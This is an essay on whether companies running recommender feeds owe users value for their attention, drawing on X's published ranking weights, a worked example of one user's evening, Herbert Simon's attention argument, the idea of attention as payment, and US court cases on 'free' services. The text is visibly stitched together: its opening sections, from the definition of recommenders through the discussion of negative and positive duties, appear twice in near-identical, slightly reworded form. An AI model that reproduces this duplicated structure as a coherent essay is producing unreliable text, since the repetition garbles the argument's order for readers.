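# Whether Recommender Systems Owe Users Value for Their Attention, and How Such a Duty Could Be Written into Their Objectives

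## What it would mean to owe users value for their attention

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, articles or songs, for a particular user. Social networks, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops all run them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) distinguishes them from search engines mainly by the absence of a query. Someone scrolling through a feed mostly sees what the system selects, without having asked for it. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) cites a figure of about six and a half hours a day for the average person's internet use. Feeds account for only part of that time, but the companies behind many of them earn their money from engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

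Whether those companies owe their users something in return is a moral question, and people disagree widely about how strong any such duty is. The answer also depends on how feeds work.

### How a feed is ranked

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes the code behind its "For You" feed. In the description that X (2026) released with the code in May, the software begins by gathering candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from the rest of the network, where a model looks for posts that match the user's history. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each post that remains, a neural network estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions, among them liking it, replying, sharing it, pausing over it, tapping "not interested" and reporting it. The software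 multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, it sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

The weights matter a great deal. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the main positive weights in August were about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Actions that signal dislike carry negative weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, puts "not interested" at −43.2 in the same month. The table applies these weights to two imaginary posts, a friend's photograph and a political quarrel, using invented probabilities and leaving out the other actions.

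| Action | Weight | Probability, photograph | Probability, quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Score | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The photograph scores slightly higher than the quarrel. Without the "not interested" row, the quarrel would score higher, 0.42 to 0.19, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. Moving the "not interested" weight past about −38 is enough to reverse the order, even if the user and the posts stay the same.

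The company chooses the objective, which is the quantity the recommender is built to maximize. The neural network supplies the probabilities, and X decides how much each action is worth. X changes these weights fairly often. In Mick's list, the "not interested" weight moves from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Two of the changes increased the penalty by exactly ten per cent, which looks more like someone's decision than something a model learned. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, though, and the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to 79. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes a reading of Twitter's 2023 formula in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet. On that reading, a reply was worth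 54 likes, compared with ten by August 2026.

The company also chooses which actions to count. The 2023 code apparently did not use predictions of whether a user would pause over a post. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this, arguing that rewarding such involuntary signals amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at. X's 2026 list does include a prediction of pausing. By Mick's reading, bookmarks are not counted, although a bookmark is a fairly good sign that a reader wants to come back.

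All 15 predictions on X's list concern things a user does on X. None of them estimates whether the user will be glad to have read the post, or what the user would otherwise have been doing. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, points out that somebody has to decide what counts as a good recommendation before anyone can build a recommender, and using a weighted sum of predicted engagement is one such decision. Stray and colleagues ask what social media companies should optimise for if they should not optimise for engagement.

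### What an hour in a feed costs

The idea that attention is a scarce resource goes back at least to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes it at length. Simon compared information to rabbits, after his neighbours bought their daughter a breeding pair. A world with many rabbits soon runs short of lettuce. Information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

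Simon also judged information systems by whether they absorb more information than they put out, because his concern was the net demand on people's attention. A recommender sifts an enormous number of posts and shows a few, but it can still increase that demand if better sifting leads someone to scroll through three hundred posts a day where they used to read forty.

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz define attention as the selective allocation of a mental resource that is scarce and rivalrous, meaning that what goes to one task is not available for another. It follows that attention has an opportunity cost, the benefit a person gives up by not using it elsewhere. For a feed, the relevant alternative is the user's outside option, which is whatever they would have done with the same time away from the recommended items.

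Suppose Ana spends an hour of her evening scrolling through a feed when she would otherwise have read a novel. The novel would have been worth 6 units to her (the units are arbitrary), spread evenly over the hour. The first twenty minutes of the feed bring news of her friends and are worth 5, and the other forty are worth 1. The feed is therefore worth 6 in total, the same as the novel, so she has lost nothing overall. But the novel would have given her 4 over the last forty minutes, so if she had switched to it after the first twenty, her hour would have been worth 9. If she had been on a delayed train with nothing to read, she would have given up almost nothing by scrolling for the same hour.

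The company can record every tap and pause in that hour, but it has no record of the novel.

### The bare argument

With these pieces in place, the case for a duty is short.

1. A person's attention is limited, and what goes to one thing is lost to others.
2. On a service that runs a recommender, the company's curation decides how users spend much of their attention.
3. The company controls that spending, through the objective it sets, and gains from it.
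4. Therefore the company owes its users a benefit for their attention.

The premise about scarcity is hard to dispute. The premise about curation is partly true. A researcher quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* says feed algorithms have "enormous amounts of power" over what people consume, but users also choose whom to follow and when to leave, and Stray and colleagues warn that a recommender's effects are difficult to separate from those of people's own behaviour. The company's gain also varies. An advertising business profits from time spent, a subscription service from keeping its subscribers, and some news publishers run recommenders without meaning to make money from them. Still, all of them gain something, or they would not run recommenders.

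The step from control and gain to duty needs defending, because neither power nor profit seems to produce an obligation of this kind by itself. A supermarket manager decides what stands at eye level and profits from it, but few people think the manager owes each shopper a good dinner. A doctor does owe patients treatment that serves their health. The doctor also has power over patients and earns a living from them, but the duty seems to rest on something else, perhaps the trust they have placed in the doctor or how little they can judge for themselves.

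So the argument needs a further premise to explain why this particular kind of control or gain creates a debt. One candidate is that attention is a payment users make in a market. Others appeal to exploitation, or to users' dependence on a company that knows far more than they do. These premises would not all support the same kind of debt.

### What kind of duty, and who would have it

Philosophers distinguish negative duties to refrain from doing something to people, such as injuring strangers, from positive duties to do something for them, such as rescuing strangers. Most people accept negative duties more readily, partly because they can usually meet them by doing nothing.

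A company that ranks posts has to put something first. Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a system to avoid the bad without also defining the good. A rule against promoting false news, for example, doesn't help an editor choose which true news to promote. In terms of X's formula, a score with only negative weights would favour whatever users were least likely to object to, and would have no other basis for ranking posts. Even a company with purely negative duties therefore needs some positive objective. I think the distinction between negative and positive duties survives, because a company could have a duty to avoid harm and still be free to choose among harmless rankings as it liked.

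## What it would mean to owe users value for their attention

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, articles or songs, for a particular user. Social networks, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops use them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from search engines mainly by the absence of a query. A person scrolling through a feed mostly sees what the system selects. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) cites a figure of about six and a half hours a day for the average person's internet use. Feeds account for only part of that time, but the companies behind many of them earn money from engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

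Whether those companies owe their users something in return is a moral question, but it also depends on how feeds work. The possible answers vary widely in strength.

### How a feed is ranked

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes the code behind its "For You" feed. In the description that X (2026) released with the code in May, the software begins by gathering candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from the rest of the network, where a model looks for posts that match the user's history. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each post that remains, a neural network estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions, among them liking it, replying, sharing it, pausing over it, tapping "not interested" and reporting it. The software multiplies each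 probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, it sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports X's main positive weights for August: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Negative feedback carries negative weights. "Not interested" stood at −43.2 in the same month, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code. The table applies these weights to two imaginary posts, a friend's photograph and a political quarrel, using invented probabilities for each action and leaving out the other actions.

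| Action | Weight | Probability, photograph | Probability, quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Score | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The photograph scores only slightly higher. Without the "not interested" row, the quarrel would score higher, 0.42 to 0.19, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. The order flips when the "not interested" weight passes about −38, with no change in the user or the posts.

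X chooses the recommender's objective, which is the quantity that engineers build it to maximize. The neural network supplies the probabilities, and X decides how much each action is worth. X changes these weights fairly often. In Mick's list, the "not interested" weight moves from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Two of the steps increase the penalty by exactly ten per cent, which looks more like somebody's decision than something a model learned. However, only the ratios between weights affect the order, and the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty relative to a like fell from about 86 to 79. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reading of Twitter's 2023 formula in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, which makes a reply worth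 54 likes. By August 2026, a reply was worth ten likes.

The company also chooses which actions to count. The 2023 code apparently did not use predictions of whether a user would pause over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* treats this as good news, because rewarding such involuntary signals spreads material that people stare at without choosing to engage with it. X's 2026 list does include a prediction of pausing. By Mick's reading, bookmarks are not counted, although a bookmark is a fairly good sign that a reader wants to come back.

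All 15 predictions on X's list concern things a user does on X. None is an estimate of whether the user will be glad to have read the post, or of what the user would otherwise have been doing. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that somebody has to specify what counts as a good recommendation before the task is well defined. A weighted sum of predicted engagement is one such specification. Stray and colleagues ask what social media recommenders should optimise for if they should not optimise for engagement.

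### What an hour in a feed costs

In a well-known 1971 essay, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that information uses up a scarce resource, the attention of the people who receive it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is soon poor in lettuce. In the same way, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends work out what their newspaper really cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

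Simon also judged information systems by whether they absorb more information than they put out. He was concerned with the net demand on people's attention, so a recommender can fail this test even though it sifts an enormous number of posts and shows only a few. If better sifting leads someone to scroll through three hundred posts a day when they used to read forty, the demand on their attention has gone up.

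Loewenstein and Wojtowicz define attention as the selective allocation of a mental resource that is scarce and rivalrous, so what goes to one task is not available for another. Attention therefore has an opportunity cost, the benefit a person gives up by not spending it elsewhere. For a feed, the relevant comparison is with the user's outside option, which is whatever they would have done with the same time away from the recommended items.

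Suppose Ana spends an hour of her evening scrolling through a feed when she would otherwise have read a novel. The novel would have been worth 6 arbitrary units to her, spread evenly over the hour. The first twenty minutes of the feed bring news of her friends and are worth 5, and the other forty are worth 1. The feed is therefore worth as much to her as the novel over the whole hour. But she would have gained 4 rather than 1 by reading for the last forty minutes, which would have brought her total to 9. If she had been on a delayed train with nothing to read, she would have given up almost nothing by scrolling for the same hour.

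The company can record every tap and pause in that hour, but it has no record of the novel.

### The bare argument

The case for a duty is short.

1. A person's attention is limited, and what goes to one thing is not available for others.
2. On a service that runs a recommender, the company's curation decides how users spend much of their attention.
3. The company controls that spending, through the objective it sets, and gains from it.
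4. Therefore the company owes its users a benefit for their attention.

The premise about scarcity is hard to dispute, and the one about curation is partly true. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes a researcher who says feed algorithms have "enormous amounts of power", but users also choose whom to follow and when to leave, and Stray and colleagues warn that a recommender's effects are difficult to separate from those of people's own behaviour. The company's gain also varies. An advertising business profits from time spent, a subscription service profits from keeping its subscribers, and some news publishers run recommenders without meaning to make money from them. All of them still gain something, since otherwise they would not run recommenders.

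The step from control and gain to duty needs defending, because neither power nor profit seems to produce an obligation of this kind by itself. A supermarket manager decides which products sit at eye level and profits from the choice, but few people think the manager owes each shopper a good dinner. Doctors also have power over patients and earn a living from them, and they do owe patients treatment that serves their health. But that duty seems to rest on something else, perhaps the trust that patients place in doctors or how little patients can judge for themselves.

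So the argument needs a further premise to explain why this kind of control or gain creates a debt. One candidate is that attention is a payment users make in a market. Others are based on exploitation, or on users' dependence on a company that knows far more than they do. These premises would not all support the same debt.

### What kind of duty, and who would have it

Philosophers distinguish negative duties, which forbid doing certain things to people (such as injuring strangers), from positive duties, which require doing something for them (such as rescuing strangers). Most people accept negative duties more readily, partly because one can usually meet them by doing nothing.

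A company that ranks posts can't avoid influencing what users see, since it has to put something first. Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a system to avoid the bad without also defining the good. A rule against promoting false news, for example, gives no guidance about which true news to promote. If X's formula had only negative weights, it would favour the posts users were least likely to object to and have no other basis for ranking them. The distinction between negative and positive duties still holds, because a company might have a duty only to avoid harm and be free to choose among harmless rankings. But it would need some positive objective to make that choice.

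Duties also differ in whether they are owed to anyone in particular. A promise creates a duty to a specific person, who has a complaint if you break it and can release you from it. A duty to give to charity is general, and no single charity can complain that you chose another. Suppose a new ranking gives nine users 2 more units of value each and a tenth user 5 fewer. The average rises by 1.3. If the company has only a general duty to benefit its users, it has done well. If it owes the duty to each of them, the tenth has a complaint, which the gains to the other nine don't answer. The idea of a return *for* someone's attention points towards a duty to each user, since each gave their own attention. Milano and colleagues note that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if nothing bad comes of it, so even an unharmed user can have a complaint.

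Software can't have duties, so any duty to give users value for their attention belongs to the company that runs the recommender system and sets its weights. The company can't easily pass that duty to users by giving them more settings to adjust. Milano and colleagues worry that such controls may merely shift responsibility onto people who are "only nominally empowered" and can't in practice manage everything needed to protect themselves.

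### Four strengths of the duty

"Owing users value" could mean at least four things, which the table lists roughly from least to most demanding. The classification and names are this report's own. The last column applies each meaning to Ana's hour, assuming the company earned 2 units from it.

| Duty | What it requires of the company | Ana's hour |
|---|---|---|
| No-harm | Not to leave users worse off through the design of the feed | Met: she is better off than she was at ten o'clock |
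| No-loss | Not to take users' time unless they get at least what the outside option would have given | Met over the whole hour, broken in the last forty minutes |
| Fair-return | To give users a fair share of the gains from their attention | Broken, unless a fair share can be nothing: the company gained 2, and she gained 0 compared with her novel |
| Best-interests | To rank for the user's good ahead of the company's | Broken, if the company could have brought the feed to an end after twenty minutes |

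Let B be the user's benefit from time in the feed, O the benefit of the outside option over the same time, and G the company's gain. The no-harm duty requires B to be at least zero, where zero means the user ends up no worse off than before, ignoring the lost time. Distress or a compulsive habit would push B below zero, but a dull hour would not. The no-loss duty requires B to be at least O. The fair-return duty requires the user's net gain, B − O, to be a fair share of the total gain, B − O + G, so someone must decide what share is fair. The best-interests duty requires the company to choose the available ranking with the highest B − O, even if another would give a higher G.

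Meeting a stronger one of the four duties doesn't always mean meeting the weaker ones. If Ana's outside option was worse than the feed, a company could meet the no-loss duty and still harm her. A company could also serve her interests faithfully while keeping most of the total gain, much as a loyal lawyer can be very well paid.

### What counts as a benefit

So far benefit has been just a number, but people have long disagreed about what makes a person better off. On one account, benefit is good experience, such as enjoyment, interest or relief from boredom. On another, it is the satisfaction of the desires a person would have after informed reflection, rather than the desires of the moment. On a third, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A report from a war zone may be miserable to read but still add to the reader's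 knowledge and be what they want on reflection. A run of funny clips may benefit the viewer only on the first account.

In harder cases, what a company should do depends on which account of value it accepts. Stray and colleagues ask what a recommender should do when a user who seems to have an eating disorder wants to see dieting videos, if research indicates that these videos lead to bad outcomes for such users. Someone who counts health as an objective good has a reason to override the request. Someone who cares about considered desires has to ask whether the user would still want the videos on reflection, and the company is not well placed to know.

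Milano and colleagues are sceptical of proposals to build recommenders around human flourishing, remarking that thousands of years of reflection have not settled what a good human life is. This is a serious difficulty for a best-interests duty but a less serious one for a no-harm duty, because the three accounts agree about many of the worst cases. A feed that leaves someone sleepless and miserable, for example, is bad for them on all three.

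Whichever account is right, a company can't observe benefit directly and has to use a measurable proxy. The main options are revealed preference, which is what people seem to want based on what they do, and stated preference, which is what they say they want. X's formula relies almost entirely on revealed preference, though tapping "not interested" is close to stating a preference. Both behaviour and answers can differ from what people would want after careful thought, and answers may also be hasty or self-flattering.

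Simon's friends with the newspapers are an early example of people's behavior not matching their judgment. Working out how much time they spent reading the paper usually caused them some alarm, but not enough to make them cancel. Either the alarm or the decision to keep subscribing could be the better guide to whether the paper was worth their time, and Simon left the question open: "Perhaps the benefits still outweigh the costs."

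## The argument that attention is a payment

Simon's friends paid money for their newspaper and then spent hours reading it. Someone who opens X or Instagram pays no money, but the companies still earn money from the visit. *Attention Capitalism* (Newman 2026), a study of how American law treats such businesses, reports that X and Meta, which owns Instagram, get about 90 per cent of their revenue from selling users' attention to advertisers, and that Google gets 75 per cent.

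The premise missing from the bare argument could be that users pay for the feed with their attention. The company accepts this payment, and anyone who accepts a payment owes something in return, as a baker who takes a customer's money owes the customer bread. This argument relies only on the ordinary morality of buying and selling, not on a special theory of platforms. But users already get the feed, so anyone who claims the company owes them more has to say what they pay and what that payment entitles them to.

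### What users hand over

Attention is an unusual form of payment because, unlike money, it doesn't pass from the user to the company, and the company can't store it. Browne and Watzl (2026), in *The attention market* (*Philosophical Studies*), deal with this by comparing attention to labour. Just as the labour market trades in the ability to influence how people use their capacity for work, they argue, the attention market trades in the ability to influence what people attend to by changing what they see and hear around them. They call this ability "attentional landscaping potential".

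When Ana opens the feed, she lets the company decide which post comes first, what plays automatically, where an advertisement appears and when her phone buzzes. These choices don't force her to look at anything, but across millions of users they shift what people look at reliably enough that advertisers pay for some control over them. The company therefore gives users a service in exchange for control over these choices, and sells part of that control to advertisers.

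If this is what users hand over, they can hardly estimate how much they are paying. Ana knows roughly how long she will scroll, but not who will bid for a place on her screen, what they will want from her or how likely they are to get it. An advertisement for a concert she would have hated to miss does her no harm, but one for a gambling site, on a bad evening, might cost her a month's rent. She also takes no part in the sale, which is between the platform and the advertisers.

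A price in this sense is different from a cost. A film costs the viewer two hours, but the cinema receives only the ticket money. Much of Ana's lost evening is likewise a cost to her that the company doesn't receive. Under British broadcasting rules, as Newman describes them, certain television channels may show no more than seven minutes of advertising an hour, so one could say that viewers pay seven minutes for fifty-three minutes of programmes. On Browne and Watzl's account, the price of a feed is larger than the minutes spent on advertisements, because the company also arranges the friends' photographs and can space them so that Ana is still scrolling when the next advertisement arrives. But nobody receives the value of the novel she didn't read, so the payment argument alone doesn't support the no-loss duty, which depends on what the novel would have been worth.

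### Calculating a price

Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, describe an implicit "attentional bargain" behind advertising and similar ways of making money from information. They also give a model from which one can work out a price. Each item has a value to the user and a value to an "advocate", which is anyone who wants the user to see it, such as an advertiser, an influencer or a public agency. Adding up these values over the whole feed, with less weight for lower positions, gives a total U for the user and V for the advocate. The platform chooses the order that maximizes the expected value of

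λU + (1 − λ)V

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the user counts.

Suppose the feed has room for one item and there are three candidates, with invented values.

| Item | Value to Ana | Value to the advertiser | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photograph | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Sponsored recipe | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
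| Insurance advertisement | 1 | 7 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

At λ = 0.5 the platform shows the recipe. Wojtowicz and colleagues define "pull" as the value the user gets as a fraction of the most the platform could have given her, here 4/6, or 0.67. "Push" is the same ratio for the advocate, here 5/7, or 0.71. Ana gets 2 units less than she would if the platform had arranged the feed solely for her benefit, and this loss can be read as the price she pays. If the advertiser had most wanted her to see the photograph, both ratios would have been 1 and this price would have been zero.

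Wojtowicz and colleagues want platforms to disclose push and pull, overall and for different groups of users, and they point out that ranking systems already compute the estimates this would require. Disclosure would partly show users what they pay. However, the model infers users' values from their behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open how closely those values track well-being. Pull also compares the feed with the best feed the platform could have built, so a feed with a perfect pull of 1 might still be worth less to Ana than her novel.

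A price in attention can also rise without anyone announcing it. Newman gives the example of American radio. Until Congress lifted the limit in 1996, a company could own at most forty stations. By 2002, one company had acquired more than 1,200. The Justice Department considered how the mergers would affect advertisers but ignored listeners. Station owners then used their new market power to run more advertising and less programming, which raised the price listeners paid in attention while the money price stayed at zero.

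### The defence from voluntary exchange

One reply to the payment argument is that both sides are content with the trade. Ana opens the app because she prefers a feed with advertisements to no feed, and the company prefers having her there. If both consent and both gain, neither owes the other anything more. This is the classical liberal defence of free markets applied to attention. It leaves people to judge for themselves whether a trade is worth making.

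Some American judges have found it natural to think of attention as a payment. In the 2001 DoubleClick case, about an internet advertising company, a federal court remarked that people who choose to watch television with advertisements do not commonly believe that the value of their attention is "unjustly taken" from them. The court saw no reason to treat websites differently. Advertising also pays for services that reach people who couldn't afford a subscription, and economists have tried to measure the consumer surplus, meaning what users gain beyond what they give up. If that surplus is large, users and companies both benefit from the exchange.

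Browne and Watzl reply that the classical liberal defence of free markets doesn't cover a market in access to external influence. Someone who overpays for a lamp can still see that it is a poor lamp. But attention plays a central part in what people experience, believe and do, so whoever arranges it may also affect users' judgement of whether the trade is worth continuing, and the defence relies on that judgement. Because users can't estimate the price, their repeated visits are weaker evidence of benefit than repeated visits to a bakery would be.

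This reply seems right about the evidence, but the same reasoning could easily count against novelists and film directors, who also arrange people's attention for money. Nobody can know in advance what a book will do to them either. The difference is presumably that novelists don't auction space in their chapters, in which case the worry depends on how much influence third parties buy. Users also learn from experience. After a hundred evenings, Ana has a fair idea of how she feels at eleven o'clock, but a much poorer idea of what the advertisements have done to her spending or opinions. Browne and Watzl's reply shows that consent can't settle whether users lose by the trade, but I don't think it shows that they do.

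Defenders of markets usually add that competition will discipline a company that takes too much of its users' attention. De Bijl, in *Externalities in the attention economy*, a post on the website of the Dutch competition regulator, accepts that this happens in well-functioning markets, but says that the real customers of an "attention broker" include advertisers and data buyers. Newman doubts that more rivalry would help users, because companies competing for a shrinking stock of attention have reason to bombard people harder, and some advertisers may prefer tired, distracted people because they are easier to persuade. Mariani (2026), in *Regulating the Attention Economy*, also rejects competition as the guiding aim for regulating these markets and defends user autonomy as the standard for antitrust.

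### Whether the market is noxious

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, use four tests from the philosopher Debra Satz to ask whether society should tolerate the attention market in its current form. A market can be noxious because it does extreme harm to individuals, harms society, relies on people who are poorly placed to choose rationally, or exploits needs so urgent that people can't bargain. A bad enough result on one test can make a market noxious. They think the attention economy does badly on all four.

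Castro and Pham's evidence is uneven. For harm to individuals, they rely mostly on the psychologist Jean Twenge's surveys, in which teenagers who spent three or more hours a day on electronic devices were 35 per cent more likely to have a suicide risk factor. They add that teenagers' mental health worsened from about 2011, as smartphones spread. They also cite three studies as signs that social media causes unhappiness rather than the reverse, but only one of these randomly assigned people to give up Facebook, for a week. The other two followed users over time. They accept that older adults may benefit. For harm to society, they cite experiments in which groups of like-minded people came out of a discussion with more extreme views, but these bear only indirectly on feeds.

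The case for weakened agency is more direct because it draws on what designers have said about their own methods. Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a popular guide for app developers, describes a cycle in which a notification prompts the user to act in the hope of a reward, the reward varies unpredictably, and the user then adds something to the product, such as a photograph, that makes another round more likely. Eyal compares the variable reward to a slot machine. Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, described the company's approach as "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". These statements are good evidence of what designers intended but weaker evidence of how well their methods worked.

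On urgent needs, Castro and Pham report that 97 per cent of final-year American high school students used social media in 2015, and that some adults need it for their jobs. This matters for the defence that the exchange is voluntary, because leaving is a poor option for a teenager whose friends make all their plans in an app.

If Castro and Pham are right, giving users more for their attention would not fix the problem. One of their examples of an intolerable market is the market in votes, which would be no more tolerable if votes sold for twice the price. Their argument therefore supports the no-harm duty and limits on design much better than it supports a fair-return duty. They propose a warning label modelled on those for cigarettes. Campbell (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention*, also concludes that the market is noxious, but prefers coercive paternalism, which restricts people's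 choices for their own good.

### What courts have made of a "free" service

A contract generally needs consideration, which means roughly that each side gives something of value. Judges therefore sometimes have to decide whether users pay for a feed, and Newman finds that some have answered both yes and no in the same case.

In *Lewis v. YouTube*, a California appeals court treated YouTube's terms of service as an enforceable contract and upheld a clause limiting YouTube's liability, partly because it considered such clauses appropriate when a company offers "a service for free to the public". In *Darnaa v. Google*, a federal court considered a similar clause and, because YouTube hosted videos at no charge, rejected the argument that the terms were unconscionable (grossly unfair). In *Song fi v. Google*, decided in a year when Google's revenue was $66 billion, another federal court enforced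 terms that dictated where users could sue. It held that people who had taken advantage of YouTube's free services could not complain about the terms.

Newman objects that if YouTube gives its service away, there is no consideration and so no contract to enforce, and if it doesn't, it has no claim to the leniency that courts might show a charity. A judge could escape the contradiction by saying that "free" meant only that users paid no money, but that would remove the reason for the leniency. Newman, who oversaw the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust cases against Amazon and Meta, picked these three examples because they were especially glaring, so they don't show how often courts reason this way. The plaintiffs had also uploaded videos, which gave YouTube something besides their attention.

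Other courts have accepted attention itself as payment. A Texas radio station promised to play at least three songs in a row or pay $25,000. A prisoner named Jennings heard only two, asked for the money and sued when the station refused. The station argued that Jennings had paid nothing for its programmes. The appeals court disagreed, since Jennings "could have listened to any station" but chose this one. In *Harris v. Time*, a California court held that opening an envelope, and so seeing the sales pitch inside, could count as consideration, but it found the harm too slight to deserve protection.

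### What the price entitles users to

Even if every court agreed that attention is a payment, users might gain little. Under contract law, courts generally don't consider whether a price was fair. In the traditional example, a peppercorn is enough to make a bargain binding, and courts intervene mainly in extreme cases, through doctrines such as unconscionability. Trading an hour's attention for a dull feed is a bad bargain, but courts would generally let it stand.

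Treating the exchange as a contract also binds users to its other terms, which the company wrote. In *Young v. Facebook*, a user said that she had received threats and pornographic images after criticizing a Facebook page. Facebook then deactivated her account, and she sued. The court accepted that her relationship with Facebook was contractual but dismissed her complaint, in part because the terms disclaimed any duty to protect users' safety. Newman concludes that in online settings, recognizing a contract usually strengthens the company's position.

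The ordinary morality of buying and selling requires more than those terms do, but still fairly little. Someone who sells a used car should tell the truth about it and should not sell a car that doesn't run. The seller needn't find the best car for the buyer's family, or tell the buyer to take the bus instead. Similarly, a company would have to be honest about what its feed ranks for, and the feed would have to serve the purpose for which the company offers it. If a company advertises its feed as a way to keep up with friends, then sets weights that bury friends' posts because quarrels between strangers bring more replies, users have the same kind of complaint as Jennings, who paid for three songs and got two. This duty constrains a recommender's objective, but a company could avoid the constraint by promising less.

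The comparison with labour supports somewhat stronger duties. Many countries require employers to pay a minimum wage, keep the workplace safe and limit working hours, even for employees who would agree to worse conditions. Legislators imposed those rules because they didn't trust bargaining to produce decent results. If users are in a similar position, with little power to negotiate and little knowledge of the price, there is a case for a fair-return duty and for a no-harm duty that the company's terms can't remove. Newman's proposals include similar limits, such as a cap on the share of the screen that advertisements may fill. But even a very good employer doesn't put its employees' interests ahead of its own, so a best-interests duty would need a basis other than payment.

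### Subscriptions and users who don't pay

Suppose Ana moves to a service that has no advertising and charges ten pounds a month. The company no longer sells access to her attention, so under the payment argument it no longer owes her anything for that attention. It still owes her something for her ten pounds, and the duties of honesty and fitness apply to that payment as they would to any other.

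Her evenings may not change much, however, because the company still wants her to renew and may decide that people who scroll for longer cancel less often. Castro and Pham note that LinkedIn and some academic networking sites, which they describe as not mainly funded by advertising, use the same kinds of hooks, though to a lesser degree. Newman adds that when a company sells a paid version of its product, the free version advertises it. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest letting users buy a "push-free" version, on which λ would equal 1. This would at least show users a price in money next to the attention they give. But if the company estimates what Ana values from what she taps, a push-free feed could keep her up as late as the old one.

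At the other extreme, some people use the service and pay nothing, for example by blocking advertisements. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that generative AI can extract the information from a web page and leave out the advertising, so its users get the content without viewing the advertisements in return. They compare this to video recorders that let people rewatch television programmes without the advertisements. If the company's duty rests only on payment, the company owes these users nothing, and they may even owe something to whoever made the content. But a feed that left a teenager sleepless and miserable would wrong the teenager just as much if they used an ad blocker, so payment can't be the only source of the no-harm duty.

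### Whether cash would settle the debt

If users are paying too much, a company could return some of the payment. Proposals for "data as labor" take a similar approach by treating users of free platforms as workers who produce data.

Paying users in cash would probably compensate them for only a small part of their time. Newman cites estimates that American adults spent well over 700 billion hours in 2016 on products that trade in attention, and that this time was worth nearly a third of the country's annual GDP, or roughly eight dollars an hour. Google's worldwide revenue in the year of the *Song fi* decision would cover less than ten cents for each of those hours. Many other companies share the hours, but even ten times Google's revenue would have come to less than a dollar an hour. An hour seems to be worth far more to the person who spends it than to the advertisers who buy part of it.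 If so, most of any fair return has to come from what the feed shows.

In Ana's case, the company gained 2 units and she gained nothing compared with reading her novel. A payment worth 1 unit would split the gain equally and meet the fair-return duty, if an equal split is fair. It would raise the value of her hour from 6 to 7, whereas a feed that ended after twenty minutes would have raised it to 9. The payment would therefore not meet a best-interests duty, just as a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug does not meet their duty by giving the patient money. Paying by the minute might make things worse, because it would give people a reason to scroll for longer, and those who most needed the money would have the strongest reason.

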